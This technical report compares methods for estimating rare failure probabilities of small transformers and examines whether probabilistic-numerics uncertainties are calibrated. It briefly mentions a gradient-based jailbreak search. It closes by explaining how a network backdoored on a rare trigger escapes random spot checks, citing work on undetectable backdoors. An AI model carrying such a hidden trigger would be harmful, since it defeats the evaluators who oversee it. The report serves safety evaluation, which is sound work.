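Prompts are discrete, but a language model turns each one into vectors of real numbers, called activations. In activation extrapolation, the tester runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to these activations or to the logits, and estimates the failure probability from the distribution's tail. Wu and Hilton call the approach non-constructive because it doesn't require an example of an input that fails, but the fitted distribution must be accurate in a region that contains no data. They tested how often the fit is accurate there, and compared the approach with two importance samplers that search for failing prompts directly.

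### The benchmark

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. They defined a failure as the model giving one designated token the highest logit. They used eight input distributions, each producing inputs of 21 to 34 independently drawn tokens. These inputs include strings of hexadecimal characters, scraps of Python code ending in a colon, random English or Spanish words, and a run of capital letters after "He screamed:".

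For each model and distribution, they randomly chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. This gave them 6,144 failure probabilities to estimate on the budget of 2¹⁶ runs. They developed the methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for the final test, which gave qualitatively the same results.

None of these failures is harmful. The Alignment Research Center concedes in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, its summary of the experiment, that a simple filter could block any single unwanted token. The center worries about behaviours that involve long stretches of generated text or actions in the outside world.

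### Searching for inputs that fail

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the tokens independent but makes some of them more likely. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of inputs from the current sampling distribution, which at first is the original one.
2. Estimate the failure probability from this batch with the usual importance weights.
3. Use gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the designated token's logit. Average these values over the batch and earlier batches, with more weight on recent ones, to get a number sᵢ(x) for token x at position i.
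4. Make the new probability of token x at position i proportional to pᵢ(x)·exp(sᵢ(x)/T), where pᵢ(x) is its original probability and T controls how strongly the sampler steers.

The final estimate is the average of the batch estimates. Suppose T is 1 and a token with an original probability of 1% has an sᵢ(x) 2 higher than every other token's. The method then samples that token at position i with a probability of about 7%, and compensates by multiplying the weight of any input that has it there by about 0.14.

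ITGIS adds up the separate effects of the tokens, so it misses interactions between them. For example, a model might produce the designated token only when the last two input tokens are identical. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole inputs instead. It samples input x with probability proportional to p(x)·exp(M(x)/T), where p(x) is the original probability of x and M(x) is the designated token's logit.

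MHIS cannot sample from that distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through the space of inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient there to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit each input with the right frequency in the long run. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding jailbreak prompts. The weights require a normalising constant, which MHIS estimates from the same samples, so it is only approximately unbiased, unlike ITGIS, which is exactly unbiased.

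### Extrapolating from activations

The simplest extrapolation method, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), measures how far the designated token's logit falls below the highest logit on each run. It fits a normal distribution to these gaps and calculates the probability that the gap reaches zero. If the average gap is 12 and the standard deviation is 2, a gap of zero is six standard deviations below the mean, so the estimated failure probability is about 10⁻⁹.

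The result depends heavily on the assumed shape. A Student-t distribution is bell-shaped like a normal (Gaussian) distribution but has heavier tails, whose weight is set by a parameter ν, the degrees of freedom. With ν = 5 and the same mean and standard deviation, it gives a failure probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, about 300,000 times higher than the normal distribution gives. Hilton recalled that the team first modelled the logits as Gaussian and found that a Gaussian fitted to the body of the distribution did not capture its tails. Splitting the logits into two pieces, which was part of that work, proved useful without the Gaussian.

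Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) is built on that split:

1. Run the model on n inputs and record the last activation vector, which has 512 coordinates and determines all the logits.
2. Whiten the vectors, meaning shift and transform them so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector for which the designated token wins. If activations were Gaussian, this would be the most likely failing activation.
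4. Split each of the n activations into a component a along that direction and a remainder b.
5. Pair every a with every b. The estimate is the share of these n² synthetic activations for which the designated token wins.

A small example has activations with only two coordinates, a and b. The designated token has two rivals and beats both when a is at least 1.5 + |b|. The shortest failing vector is then (1.5, 0), so a is the component along the chosen direction. Eight runs give these whitened activations:

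| Run | a | b | Value of a needed to fail with this b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

None of the eight runs fails, so naive sampling gives an estimate of zero. But the a from run 1 would cause a failure if paired with the b from run 6, 7 or 8. Three of the 64 pairs fail, so QLD's estimate is 3/64, or 4.7%.

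The last column also shows how QLD avoids checking every pair. For each b, the failing values of a form a single interval, so after sorting the a values, the algorithm only has to count how many fall inside it. 2¹⁶ runs give 2³² pairs, which matches the number of runs used for the reference values.

The potential gain from pairing is large. Suppose a failure requires an unusual a and an unusual b, each occurring independently with probability √p. In n runs, each occurs about n√p times, so the relative error is about √(2/(n√p)). With 2¹⁶ runs, this is 17% at p = 10⁻⁶ and nearly 100% at p = 10⁻⁹, where the runs contain only about two useful values of each. Naive sampling with the same number of runs would have an error of about 390% at 10⁻⁶. The gain shrinks when the two probabilities are unequal, and pairing adds nothing if a alone decides the outcome.

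### Why importance sampling won the first comparison

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Because the methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and distribution by minimising the loss on the other tokens.

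Both importance samplers beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD. GLD barely beat assigning every token the same well-chosen constant, which is effectively what naive sampling does after the adjustment. Results varied a lot between input distributions. Of the two samplers, ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. The Alignment Research Center attributes this to larger models being harder to approximate as linear functions and more likely to respond to combinations of tokens.

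The samplers most likely succeeded because they could often find failing inputs. The models are small and the inputs short, so gradients are useful for guiding the search, and each failing input found is direct evidence about the model. QLD instead relies on an assumption about activations it never observed. The samplers' lead might have been larger with more advanced methods, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which the center did not try.

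For other functions, search can be computationally infeasible. The center's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit scrambled code. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random immediately gives a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Because of cases like this, the center remains more interested in extrapolation than in search, although search performed better.

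Gabriel Wu's undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), reports that the team also tried estimators that passed means and covariances through the transformer layer by layer. These estimators performed poorly because the true activations were "highly non-Gaussian", especially for input distributions with few possible values.

### A score that stays finite at zero

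Parulekar and Liu object that the adjustment axᶜ + b requires knowing the true probabilities. A tester in a real audit wouldn't know them and would have only the raw estimates. The adjustment also hides errors in those estimates, because it replaces zeros with a sensible positive number and corrects a method that is consistently too high or too low.

Their alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, can score raw estimates. For a true probability p and an estimate e, it is

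loss = p^(α−2) ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from p to e.

The factor in front makes the loss from a tenfold error about the same at every true probability. The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The parameter α sets the relative penalties for overestimates and underestimates, which are about equal at α = 1.5. Higher values penalize underestimates more. Setting α = 2 and ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. The minimum is always at e = p, so a method can't improve its expected score by deliberately raising or lowering its estimate.

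With α = 1.5 and ε close to zero, an estimate that is too high or too low by a factor of m has a loss of 2√m + 2/√m − 4, which is 3.0 for a factor of 10 and 16.2 for a factor of 100.

The loss for an estimate of zero depends on ε, which the evaluator chooses. With Parulekar and Liu's value of 3.5 × 10⁻¹², the loss is about 30 when the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 when it is 10⁻⁵. The exact losses of methods that often return zero therefore mean little, and Parulekar and Liu found that those losses fell steeply as ε increased. Their main comparisons between methods that rarely return zero barely changed.

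### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also propose a new estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). It applies multilevel splitting to activations, so it doesn't need to define when two prompts are close. As before, the score is the designated token's logit minus the highest other logit.

1. Run the model on 65,536 inputs, record the last activations and whiten them.
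2. Assume a distribution for the whitened activations, which Parulekar and Liu call the prior. They give every coordinate an independent Student-t distribution with ν = 5.
3. Start with 2,000 recorded activations, set a threshold that 40% of them reach, and discard the rest.
4. Copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again. Move each copy 900 times by a small random step that also drifts towards more probable activations under the prior, and reject any step that would take it below the threshold.
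5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with rising thresholds until the threshold is zero, then multiply the surviving fractions together.

Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels. The method estimates the failure probability under the assumed prior, so even a perfect run gives the wrong answer if the prior is wrong. Like QLD, it can also reach activations that no string of tokens produces.

Parulekar and Liu ran the four methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, without the adjustment. These are the average losses:

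| Penalty | Layers | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal (α = 1.5) | 1 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| Equal (α = 1.5) | 2 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| Equal (α = 1.5) | 4 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| Harsher on underestimates (α = 2) | 1 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| Harsher on underestimates (α = 2) | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Harsher on underestimates (α = 2) | 4 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

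The importance samplers fell from first place to last, mainly because they often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Part of the change comes from a bug that Parulekar and Liu fixed in the published QLD code, which improved QLD's results. Wu and Hilton scored each method by how well its output tracked the true probabilities after correction, and the samplers did well by that standard. Their raw estimates would be much less useful for a safety test, because a large share of them are zero.

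QLD and GA-AMLS also swap ranks when the loss penalizes underestimates more heavily. QLD tends to overestimate, which this loss penalizes only lightly. On the Python inputs ending in a colon, QLD's average loss for the one-layer model is 5.3 at α = 2, which corresponds to estimates around 500 times too high. Parulekar and Liu suggest that such a method may be preferable for a catastrophic-risk audit, while GA-AMLS suits a tester who also wants to avoid false alarms.

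QLD's upward bias isn't a reliable safety margin. On the hexadecimal inputs, its average loss was 14,600 for the two-layer model and 6,750 for the four-layer model. At α = 2, overestimating a probability in this range gives a loss of at most about 20, so losses this large must come from underestimates. The hexadecimal inputs account for nearly all of QLD's loss in the last two rows of the table.

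The ranking also depends on how rare the failures are. For probabilities between about 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁸, where the reference values are accurate to about 14%, GA-AMLS had the lower loss on all three models under equal penalties. Above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD did better by 15 to 89 on the two-layer model and by 10 to 31 on the four-layer model.

None of the four methods is accurate in absolute terms. The true probabilities lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so a tester who answered 10⁻⁷ for every token would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100. Under equal penalties, the tester's loss would never exceed 16.2 and would average about 5, given how the true probabilities are spread, while the best average in the table is 17. Under the harsher penalty, answering 10⁻⁶ for every token would give an average loss of about 3, compared with 7.9 for the best method.

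The comparison is a little unfair, because the guess relies on knowing the range the tokens came from. Wu and Hilton included a constant as a baseline, and their methods beat it, but only after an adjustment that used the true probabilities. Together, the two sets of results suggest that the estimates contain information about which tokens are rarer, but can be wrong by orders of magnitude.

### Uncorrelated but not independent

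QLD would be unbiased if a and b were independent, but whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. In the eight-run example, a and b have zero covariance because run 1 contributes 2 × 1, run 2 contributes −2 × 1, and the other runs contribute nothing. But b equals 1 whenever a is far from zero, so the two are dependent.

If the same pattern holds for every input, a = 2 never occurs with b = 0. The true failure probability is then zero, and QLD's estimate of 4.7% comes entirely from combinations that the model can't produce. More runs would not help, because they would generate more of the same impossible pairs. QLD can also underestimate the failure probability, as it would if large values of a occurred mainly with values of b near zero.

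Zero correlation implies independence for jointly Gaussian variables, but language-model activations are far from Gaussian, and a few of their coordinates take values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Whitening evens out the variances but need not remove the dependence or the heavy tails. Parulekar and Liu found that the resulting error is mainly overestimation and is worst for the rarest tokens.

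GA-AMLS does not avoid the problem, as they acknowledge, because its prior also treats the coordinates as independent. It does make the assumption easy to change. They tested several priors on twelve tokens with the two-layer model and counted how often the estimate was at least 1,000 times too low. For the hexadecimal inputs, the results were:

| Prior for each coordinate | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
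| --- | --- |
| Student-t, ν = 3 (heaviest tails) | 0% |
| Student-t, ν = 5 (the default) | 8% |
| Student-t, ν = 10 | 50% |
| Gaussian | 92% |

With a Gaussian prior, eleven of the twelve estimates were too low by a factor of 1,000 or more. The choice of prior made little difference for the English words or the Python inputs ending in a colon, so a tester who checked only those would not have known that it mattered elsewhere.

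Some of this effect may come from the width of the prior rather than the shape of its tails. The published algorithm gives each coordinate a scale of 1, and a Student-t distribution with that scale has variance ν/(ν − 2). This variance is 3 for ν = 3 and 1.67 for ν = 5, while the whitened activations have variance 1. A prior that is too wide makes extreme activations more likely, as heavy tails do.

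Parulekar and Liu also tried a Student-t prior whose coordinates share a tail, so that when one is extreme the others tend to be too. This removed the one remaining severe underestimate on the hexadecimal inputs. A plausible reason is that, by the central limit theorem, a direction mixing many independent coordinates is closer to Gaussian than any single coordinate, whereas a shared tail stays heavy in every direction.

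When Parulekar and Liu repeated the estimates five times for 264 combinations of token, model and input distribution, random variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the logarithm of the error. The random moves also seemed to explore each level well enough. Getting consistent answers from repeated runs of GA-AMLS is therefore almost no evidence that the answers are right.

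### Other assumed shapes

Assumptions about the scores of prompts run into the same difficulty as assumptions about activations. Jones and colleagues' forecasts assume that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which builds on their method, points out that this does not hold for Gaussian, log-normal, power-law or bounded tails. When this logarithm is plotted against the score, a power-law tail flattens out, so a straight line predicts too few extreme scores, while a Gaussian tail bends downwards, so the line predicts too many. On natural prompts, the highest scores in deployment lay above the fitted line, so the forecast was too low.

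Both kinds of test evaluate distributions fitted to a random sample. Neither tests the main proposal from probabilistic numerics, which is to put a Gaussian process on the network's score as a function of its input. The Gaussian in that proposal describes uncertainty about the score of a particular input, whereas the Gaussian that failed on the hexadecimal strings describes how activations vary across inputs.

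Running the network where the surrogate's uncertainty is high can also reveal some of a Gaussian-process method's errors. QLD and GA-AMLS can't check a synthetic activation this way, because there may be no prompt that produces it. But a poorly chosen covariance function could give the surrogate too little uncertainty about prompts that haven't been run. Wu and Hilton's reference probabilities would allow a direct test of the Gaussian-process method, with its prior on the same logit gap and the same budget of 2¹⁶ runs.

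## Are the stated uncertainties calibrated?

Probabilistic numerics produces a posterior distribution, while most other methods produce a single number. The posterior is useful only if it reasonably reflects the estimate's error. If a method reports a 95% interval from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ and the true failure probability is 10⁻³, the tester would have been better off with no interval.

### Calibration when the answer is fixed

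A network has only one failure probability under a given input distribution, and an interval either contains it or doesn't. A deterministic method gives the same interval every time it is run, so there is no frequency to compare with the stated 95%. Naive sampling avoids this problem because its draws are random, and its 3/N bound is wrong in at most 5% of repetitions for any network.

A deterministic method gives the same interval every time it runs on the same problem, so its calibration has to be judged over a class of problems. The method is calibrated if its 95% intervals contain the right answer for about 95% of the problems in the class, and likewise for every other percentage.

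Cockayne, Graham and colleagues (2020), in *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated*, turned this idea into formal tests. The tests apply to any procedure that takes a starting belief and some data and returns a probability distribution. The stricter one has four steps:

1. Draw a true answer at random from the starting belief.
2. Generate the data that the method would see if this were the answer, such as a function's values at the evaluation points.
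3. Run the method, and record what share of its output distribution lies below the true answer.
4. Repeat this many times, and check whether the recorded shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If a method's stated uncertainties are calibrated, the true value falls in the lowest tenth of the output distribution for 10% of problems, in the next tenth for another 10%, and so on. If the method is overconfident, the true value falls in the tails too often and a histogram of its percentiles is U-shaped. If the method is too cautious, the histogram has a hump in the middle. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions, can show whether the departure from calibration is more than chance. When the answer has many components, the tester has to choose a number that summarises it, and a method can pass with one summary and fail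 with another. A method is strongly calibrated if it passes with every summary.

Cockayne and colleagues also define weak calibration, which is easier to test. The tester draws one sample from each output distribution and checks whether the pooled samples follow the starting belief. This test can miss large errors. Suppose the true answer θ has a standard normal distribution and the observation y is θ plus independent standard normal noise. The correct posterior then has mean y/2 and variance 1/2. A method that reports the same variance but a mean of −y/2 is still weakly calibrated, because its pooled samples follow the starting belief. But its 95% intervals contain the true answer only 62% of the time.

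A method can be strongly calibrated without being useful. For example, a method that ignores the data and always returns the starting belief is strongly calibrated. When estimating failure probabilities, such a method would give every network the same distribution, which is the spread of failure probabilities across all networks in the class. Its intervals would have perfect coverage, but the tester would learn nothing from them about any particular network.

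The choice of test problems matters just as much. Exact Bayesian inference is always strongly calibrated over problems drawn from its own prior, so testing a Gaussian-process method on draws from that Gaussian process mainly checks that the software works correctly. A more informative test uses problems that people want to solve. For this report's question, these would be trained networks whose failure probabilities are already known from a method that requires more computation.

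### Quadrature and interpolation

Bayesian quadrature with a fixed prior is therefore calibrated over functions drawn from that prior. In practice nobody knows the right scale for the prior, so users usually estimate it from the evaluations. They write the covariance function as σ²k(x, x′) and choose the σ that makes the observed values most probable. For a prior with mean zero this gives σ̂² = yᵀK⁻¹y/N, where y is the vector of the N observed values and K is the matrix of values of k for each pair of evaluation points. In the Brownian-motion example, where the function rose to 0.8 and then fell to 0.6, σ̂² is 0.68, and the stated standard deviation of the integral falls from 0.14 to 0.12.

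If the prior has the right shape and only σ is unknown, we can calculate exactly how estimating σ affects calibration. The error divided by its correct standard deviation is standard normal, and Nσ̂²/σ² is independent of it and has a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom. The error divided by its stated standard deviation, which uses σ̂ in place of σ, therefore follows a Student-t distribution with N degrees of freedom rather than a normal distribution. This holds for the integral and for the function's value at any single unevaluated point.

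| Evaluations | Actual coverage of 95% intervals | How often an error occurs that should occur once in a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 81% | 1 in 48 |
| 10 | 92% | 1 in 2,600 |
| 50 | 94% | 1 in 115,000 |

With ten evaluations, the intervals lose so little coverage that a test would need hundreds of problems to detect the loss, but the stated probability of an extreme error is nearly 400 times too low. In this case, a simple remedy is to use the Student-t distribution for the intervals. The interval in the Brownian-motion example would then run from 0.04 to 1.06 instead of from 0.32 to 0.78.

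That remedy fails if the prior has the wrong shape. Cockayne and colleagues tested an unknown function equal to (1 + x) times a draw from a Gaussian process with constant variance, for x between 0 and 1, so its typical size doubled across the interval. The fitted model used the correct length scale but assumed a single σ, estimated from the function's values at ten random points. This estimate averages over the interval, so the model is too cautious near x = 0 and overconfident near x = 1.

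They used half of their simulations to find the value of x where miscalibration was easiest to detect, and the other half to test calibration there. This test detected the problem more reliably than one fixed at x = 0.5, where the compromise is about right. They cite a 2020 paper by Karvonen and others for the general point that estimating σ makes the interval widths adapt roughly to the data but isn't enough for strong calibration.

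### Linear solvers

Researchers have studied calibration most closely for solvers of linear systems, Ax = b, where A is a known matrix, b is a known vector and x is unknown. Every Gaussian-process calculation includes such a system, with K as the matrix. The conjugate gradient method approaches x in a series of steps, and people usually stop it early. BayesCG is a probabilistic version that returns a Gaussian distribution over x.

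BayesCG chooses its search directions using b, which depends on the unknown x, but updates its prior as if the directions had nothing to do with x. The directions therefore carry information about x that improves the answer but isn't reflected in the stated uncertainty. The adaptive searches for failures described earlier don't have this fault, because they choose each new input using only the values already observed, and the posterior conditions on all of those values.

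*Statistical Properties of the Probabilistic Numeric Linear Solver BayesCG* (Reid, Ipsen and colleagues, 2022) measured the consequences on a system with 1,806 unknowns. It used the Z-statistic, the squared error in units of the posterior covariance. For a calibrated solver, the average Z-statistic equals the number of dimensions in which the posterior is still uncertain. A lower average means the solver is too cautious, and a higher one means it is overconfident. The table gives the average, with the value for a calibrated solver in brackets.

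| Version of BayesCG | After 10 steps | After 300 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random directions | 1,790 (1,800) | 1,500 (1,510) |
| Usual directions, prior covariance A⁻¹ | 51.9 (1,800) | 0.000013 (1,560) |
| Prior built from all of the solver's steps | 631 (566) | 201 (152) |
| Practical version, using 50 extra steps | 319 (50) | 194 (50) |

The solver is calibrated when its directions are random, because they no longer depend on x. But it is also nearly useless, since 300 steps reduce its average squared error by only about a sixth, whereas the usual directions reduce it to a few millionths. With the usual directions and the prior covariance A⁻¹, the errors after 300 steps are about 10,000 times smaller than the posterior implies.

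The last two rows use a prior designed to match the solver's actual progress. The full version requires running the solver to the end, which defeats the purpose, so the practical version estimates the remaining error from 50 further steps. After ten steps, its errors are about 2.5 times larger than stated. Reid and colleagues still call it only slightly optimistic, because the total squared error averages 57.2, close to the 53.9 that the posterior implies. The posterior's overall error size is accurate, but its uncertainty is too small in some directions, which could badly mislead someone who needs one particular component of x.

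*Randomised Postiterations for Calibrated BayesCG* (Vyas, Hegde and Cockayne, 2025) proposes a fix. As in the practical version, the method takes extra steps after the solver stops. Each extra step would normally move the estimate some amount towards x. The new method multiplies that amount by 1 + z, where z is a standard normal number drawn afresh for each step, and reports the original amount as the standard deviation in that direction. If the extra steps continued to the end, the remaining error in each direction would be exactly z times the stated standard deviation.

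They tested this on random linear systems with 100 unknowns, running 10,000 simulations per setting. When the extra steps continued until the residual (the mismatch between Ax and b) was 10⁻⁵ of the size of b, the histogram looked uniform, while the older method gave a U shape, which indicates overconfidence. When the extra steps stopped at 10⁻², the new method was also overconfident, though less severely. This happens because the posterior assigns no uncertainty to directions the solver hasn't explored.

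The repair achieves calibration by adding noise to a more accurate answer. Vyas and colleagues discuss the objection that the user could simply keep the more accurate answer, and reply that a calibrated one is sometimes more useful. In their example, a solver's output is used to estimate a physical parameter. Stopping the solver early without allowing for the error gave a narrow posterior in the wrong place, while the randomised version gave a wider one with more weight near the true value. They also note that calibration is independent of how quickly the posterior narrows, so a posterior that never narrows can still be calibrated. This applies to every method here.

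Their theorem also needs no class of problems because, like the guarantee for naive sampling, it averages over the random numbers inside the algorithm.

### Differential-equation solvers

Cockayne and colleagues also tested five probabilistic solvers for ordinary differential equations on a model of predator and prey populations. They drew 100 sets of coefficients at random and compared each solver's distribution for the two final populations with the true values.

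The five solvers clearly failed nine of the ten tests of strong calibration, some because they were overconfident and others because they were too cautious. The exception was one solver's distribution for the first population, perhaps because that solver searched a grid of settings for its Gaussian process. None of the five failed the test of weak calibration, even under many other settings, but that test is too weak for this to be much evidence of good calibration.

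Cockayne and colleagues ran the strong test with only one setting per solver, and they caution against general conclusions about any solver. Still, they tested published methods on a standard two-variable problem. Most such solvers use a default Gaussian process, chosen for mathematical convenience, and estimate its parameters while running. A tester who models a network's score with a Gaussian process would be doing much the same.

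### Intervals for a failure probability

The 95% interval from Sorokin and Rao, described earlier, extends 20ε either side of the estimate, where ε is the expected share of mislabelled inputs. The derivation is short enough to show where the guarantee comes from. Let P be the true failure probability and P̂ the total probability of the inputs labelled as failing. Then

P − P̂ = (probability of missed failures) − (probability of false alarms).

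The size of this difference can't exceed the sum of the two terms, which is the total probability of mislabelled inputs. That total has expected value ε, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20ε with probability at most 5%.

Both steps make the interval wider than necessary. The first ignores the partial cancellation between missed failures and false alarms. The second allows for the worst possible distribution. If the error were normally distributed with an average size of ε, an interval of 2.5ε on each side would be enough, so the actual interval is about eight times too wide. Sorokin and Rao also derive an interval centred on the posterior mean, but it is never narrower, and for rare failures it can be nearly twice as wide.

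The guarantee assumes that the score is a draw from the Gaussian process. Sorokin and Rao fit the covariance function's parameters to the evaluations in their experiments, and the theorem doesn't account for errors in that fit. They also calculate ε numerically from a large set of points, and suggest that a fully rigorous interval should include the error from this step.

The intervals contained the true value in all five test problems with known answers. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a method with only 55% coverage would do the same about 5% of the time. The sixth example, the chance that a tsunami's height exceeds three metres, has no known answer. *Algorithms and Scientific Software for Quasi-Monte Carlo, Fast Gaussian Process Regression*, a doctoral thesis (Sorokin, 2025), presents the same project, so it isn't independent confirmation.

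Most other work on failure probabilities measures something other than calibration. The repeated runs by Bect and colleagues show how much the estimate varies with the algorithm's random numbers on one function, but not how often an interval would contain the truth across many functions. Calibration matters here because their algorithm uses the posterior to decide when to stop. If the posterior is overconfident, the algorithm stops too early, which makes the estimate less accurate.

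### Good coverage with a wrong tail

The posterior equals the prior at inputs far from every evaluation, so the failure probability there depends on how far the threshold is from the mean under the prior. Suppose the prior mean is 0, the threshold is 4, and nearly all inputs are far from any evaluation. The surrogate labels all of those inputs as safe, so Sorokin and Rao's interval runs from zero to 20 times the inputs' average failure probability.

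| Prior standard deviation | Failure chance of an unexplored input | Upper end of the 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.2 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0086 |
| 1.5 | 0.0038 | 0.077 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.46 |

Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2 increases the estimate about 700-fold without any new data. If the true failure probability is 0.001, the interval for a standard deviation of 1 excludes it and the interval for 1.2 includes it. The extra width from Markov's inequality offers little protection against an error in the standard deviation.

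The estimate is very sensitive to the standard deviation because the normal distribution falls steeply in the tail. When the failure threshold is four standard deviations from the mean, a 1% increase in the standard deviation raises the failure probability by about 18%. At six standard deviations, the same increase raises it by about 44%, so the estimate becomes more sensitive as failures get rarer.

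A coverage test on ordinary scores might not reveal the error. In the earlier example, the function's scale grows from 1 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1. If the fitted model uses the root-mean-square value, 1.53, everywhere, then for inputs far from any evaluation its 95% intervals contain the true score 99.7% of the time at x = 0 and 87% at x = 1. The average over such inputs, spread evenly over x, is 94.6%, which almost any tester would accept.

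With a threshold of 4, the model gives a failure probability of 0.0044, reasonably close to the true value of 0.0065. With a threshold of 8, it gives 8 × 10⁻⁸, but the true value is 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, about 40 times higher. About 90% of these failures occur at inputs with x above 0.8. The tail depends almost entirely on the inputs where scores vary most, while average coverage weights all parts of the input space equally.

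By the 3/N bound, a direct test of the tail would need about 3 million runs without a failure to show that events with a stated chance of 10⁻⁶ are that rare. Naive sampling needs the same number to establish that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁶, so a tester who could do that many runs would not need the surrogate.

Good calibration on common quantities is necessary, but it is little evidence of good calibration on rare ones. Checking common quantities can reveal a prior that is wrong everywhere by a factor of two. But priors that agree about ordinary scores and differ in the tail will do equally well on this check, even though their failure probabilities can differ by orders of magnitude.

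### Learning the scale and evaluating near the threshold

Defenders of the approach can reply that nobody should use a fixed, arbitrary scale. Bect and colleagues re-estimate the variance and length scales of their Gaussian process after every evaluation. They also recommend occasional checks by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each evaluated score from the others and compares the prediction with the actual value. This would quickly rule out a standard deviation of 2 if the right one were 1 everywhere.

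However, estimating tail probabilities requires a far more accurate scale than ordinary predictions do. With N evaluations and a prior of the right shape, the estimated scale has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2N). For 61 evaluations, as in one of Bect and colleagues' runs, this is 9%. If the estimate is 1, the range within two standard errors is 0.82 to 1.18. Over that range, the failure probability of an unexplored input with a threshold of 4 rises from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.5 × 10⁻⁴. Determining that probability to within 10% would take about 14,000 evaluations, even if the scale were the same everywhere.

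Their better reply is that the algorithm runs the real function on inputs near the threshold, where the prior matters most, and each run reduces the uncertainty around it. Suppose an input's predicted score is 4 below the threshold, and nearby evaluations have reduced the posterior standard deviation to 0.25. If the right scale is twice as large, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the failure chance is still below 10⁻¹⁵, so the scale no longer matters for that input. Calibration can also be tested with relatively few runs on inputs near the predicted boundary. About 900 runs on inputs with a stated failure chance of 10% would measure the actual failure rate to within 10% of its value.

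This probably explains why Bect and colleagues got accurate answers near 10⁻⁸ with so few evaluations. Their problems had at most six inputs, so a few dozen points could resolve the uncertainty over most of the space that mattered. For a network with thousands of inputs, most of the input distribution may stay far from any evaluation, so the estimate still depends on the prior there.

The remaining option is to report how much the estimate depends on the prior. Sorokin and Rao caution that their results depend heavily on it. A tester could repeat the calculation for every scale and covariance function that the evaluations haven't ruled out, and report the full range of estimates. In the example with 61 evaluations, the range from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ would satisfy someone who can accept one failure in a thousand inputs, but not someone who needs fewer than one in a million.

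## Which failures known from numerical analysis carry over?

Where evaluations are sparse, a Gaussian-process estimate depends on its prior. Numerical analysts have studied for decades how badly an integration rule can fail in such places. Most of their theorems assume that an algorithm can only evaluate the function at chosen points. A tester who has the network's weights knows much more about the function, so it isn't obvious how far the theorems apply.

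### Regions that no evaluation reaches

Suppose two networks give the same score on every input except a set with probability 10⁻⁶, on which only the second network fails. An algorithm that never evaluates an input from that set gets the same data from both networks, so it returns the same estimate. Choosing inputs adaptively doesn't prevent this, because both networks return the same score on each input the algorithm evaluates, so it picks the same next input for both. The Gaussian-process variance is also the same. With a fixed prior, it depends only on which inputs the algorithm evaluated, and if the algorithm refits the prior, it does so using identical data.

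*The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions* (Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues, 2012) describes the standard proof based on this idea. The proof starts with a "fooling function" f, which is zero at every evaluated point but has a large integral. Since f and −f produce the same data, an algorithm must give both the same estimate, and that estimate is wrong by at least the size of f's integral for at least one of them.

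A network that misbehaves only on a rare trigger can mislead a tester in the same way. If one input in a million contains the trigger, 1,000 random inputs have a 0.1% chance of including it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that has an outside company train its loan classifier. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on held-out data, but random spot checks will not show how it behaves on rare inputs. Modelling the score helps only if the score starts to rise when only part of the trigger is present.

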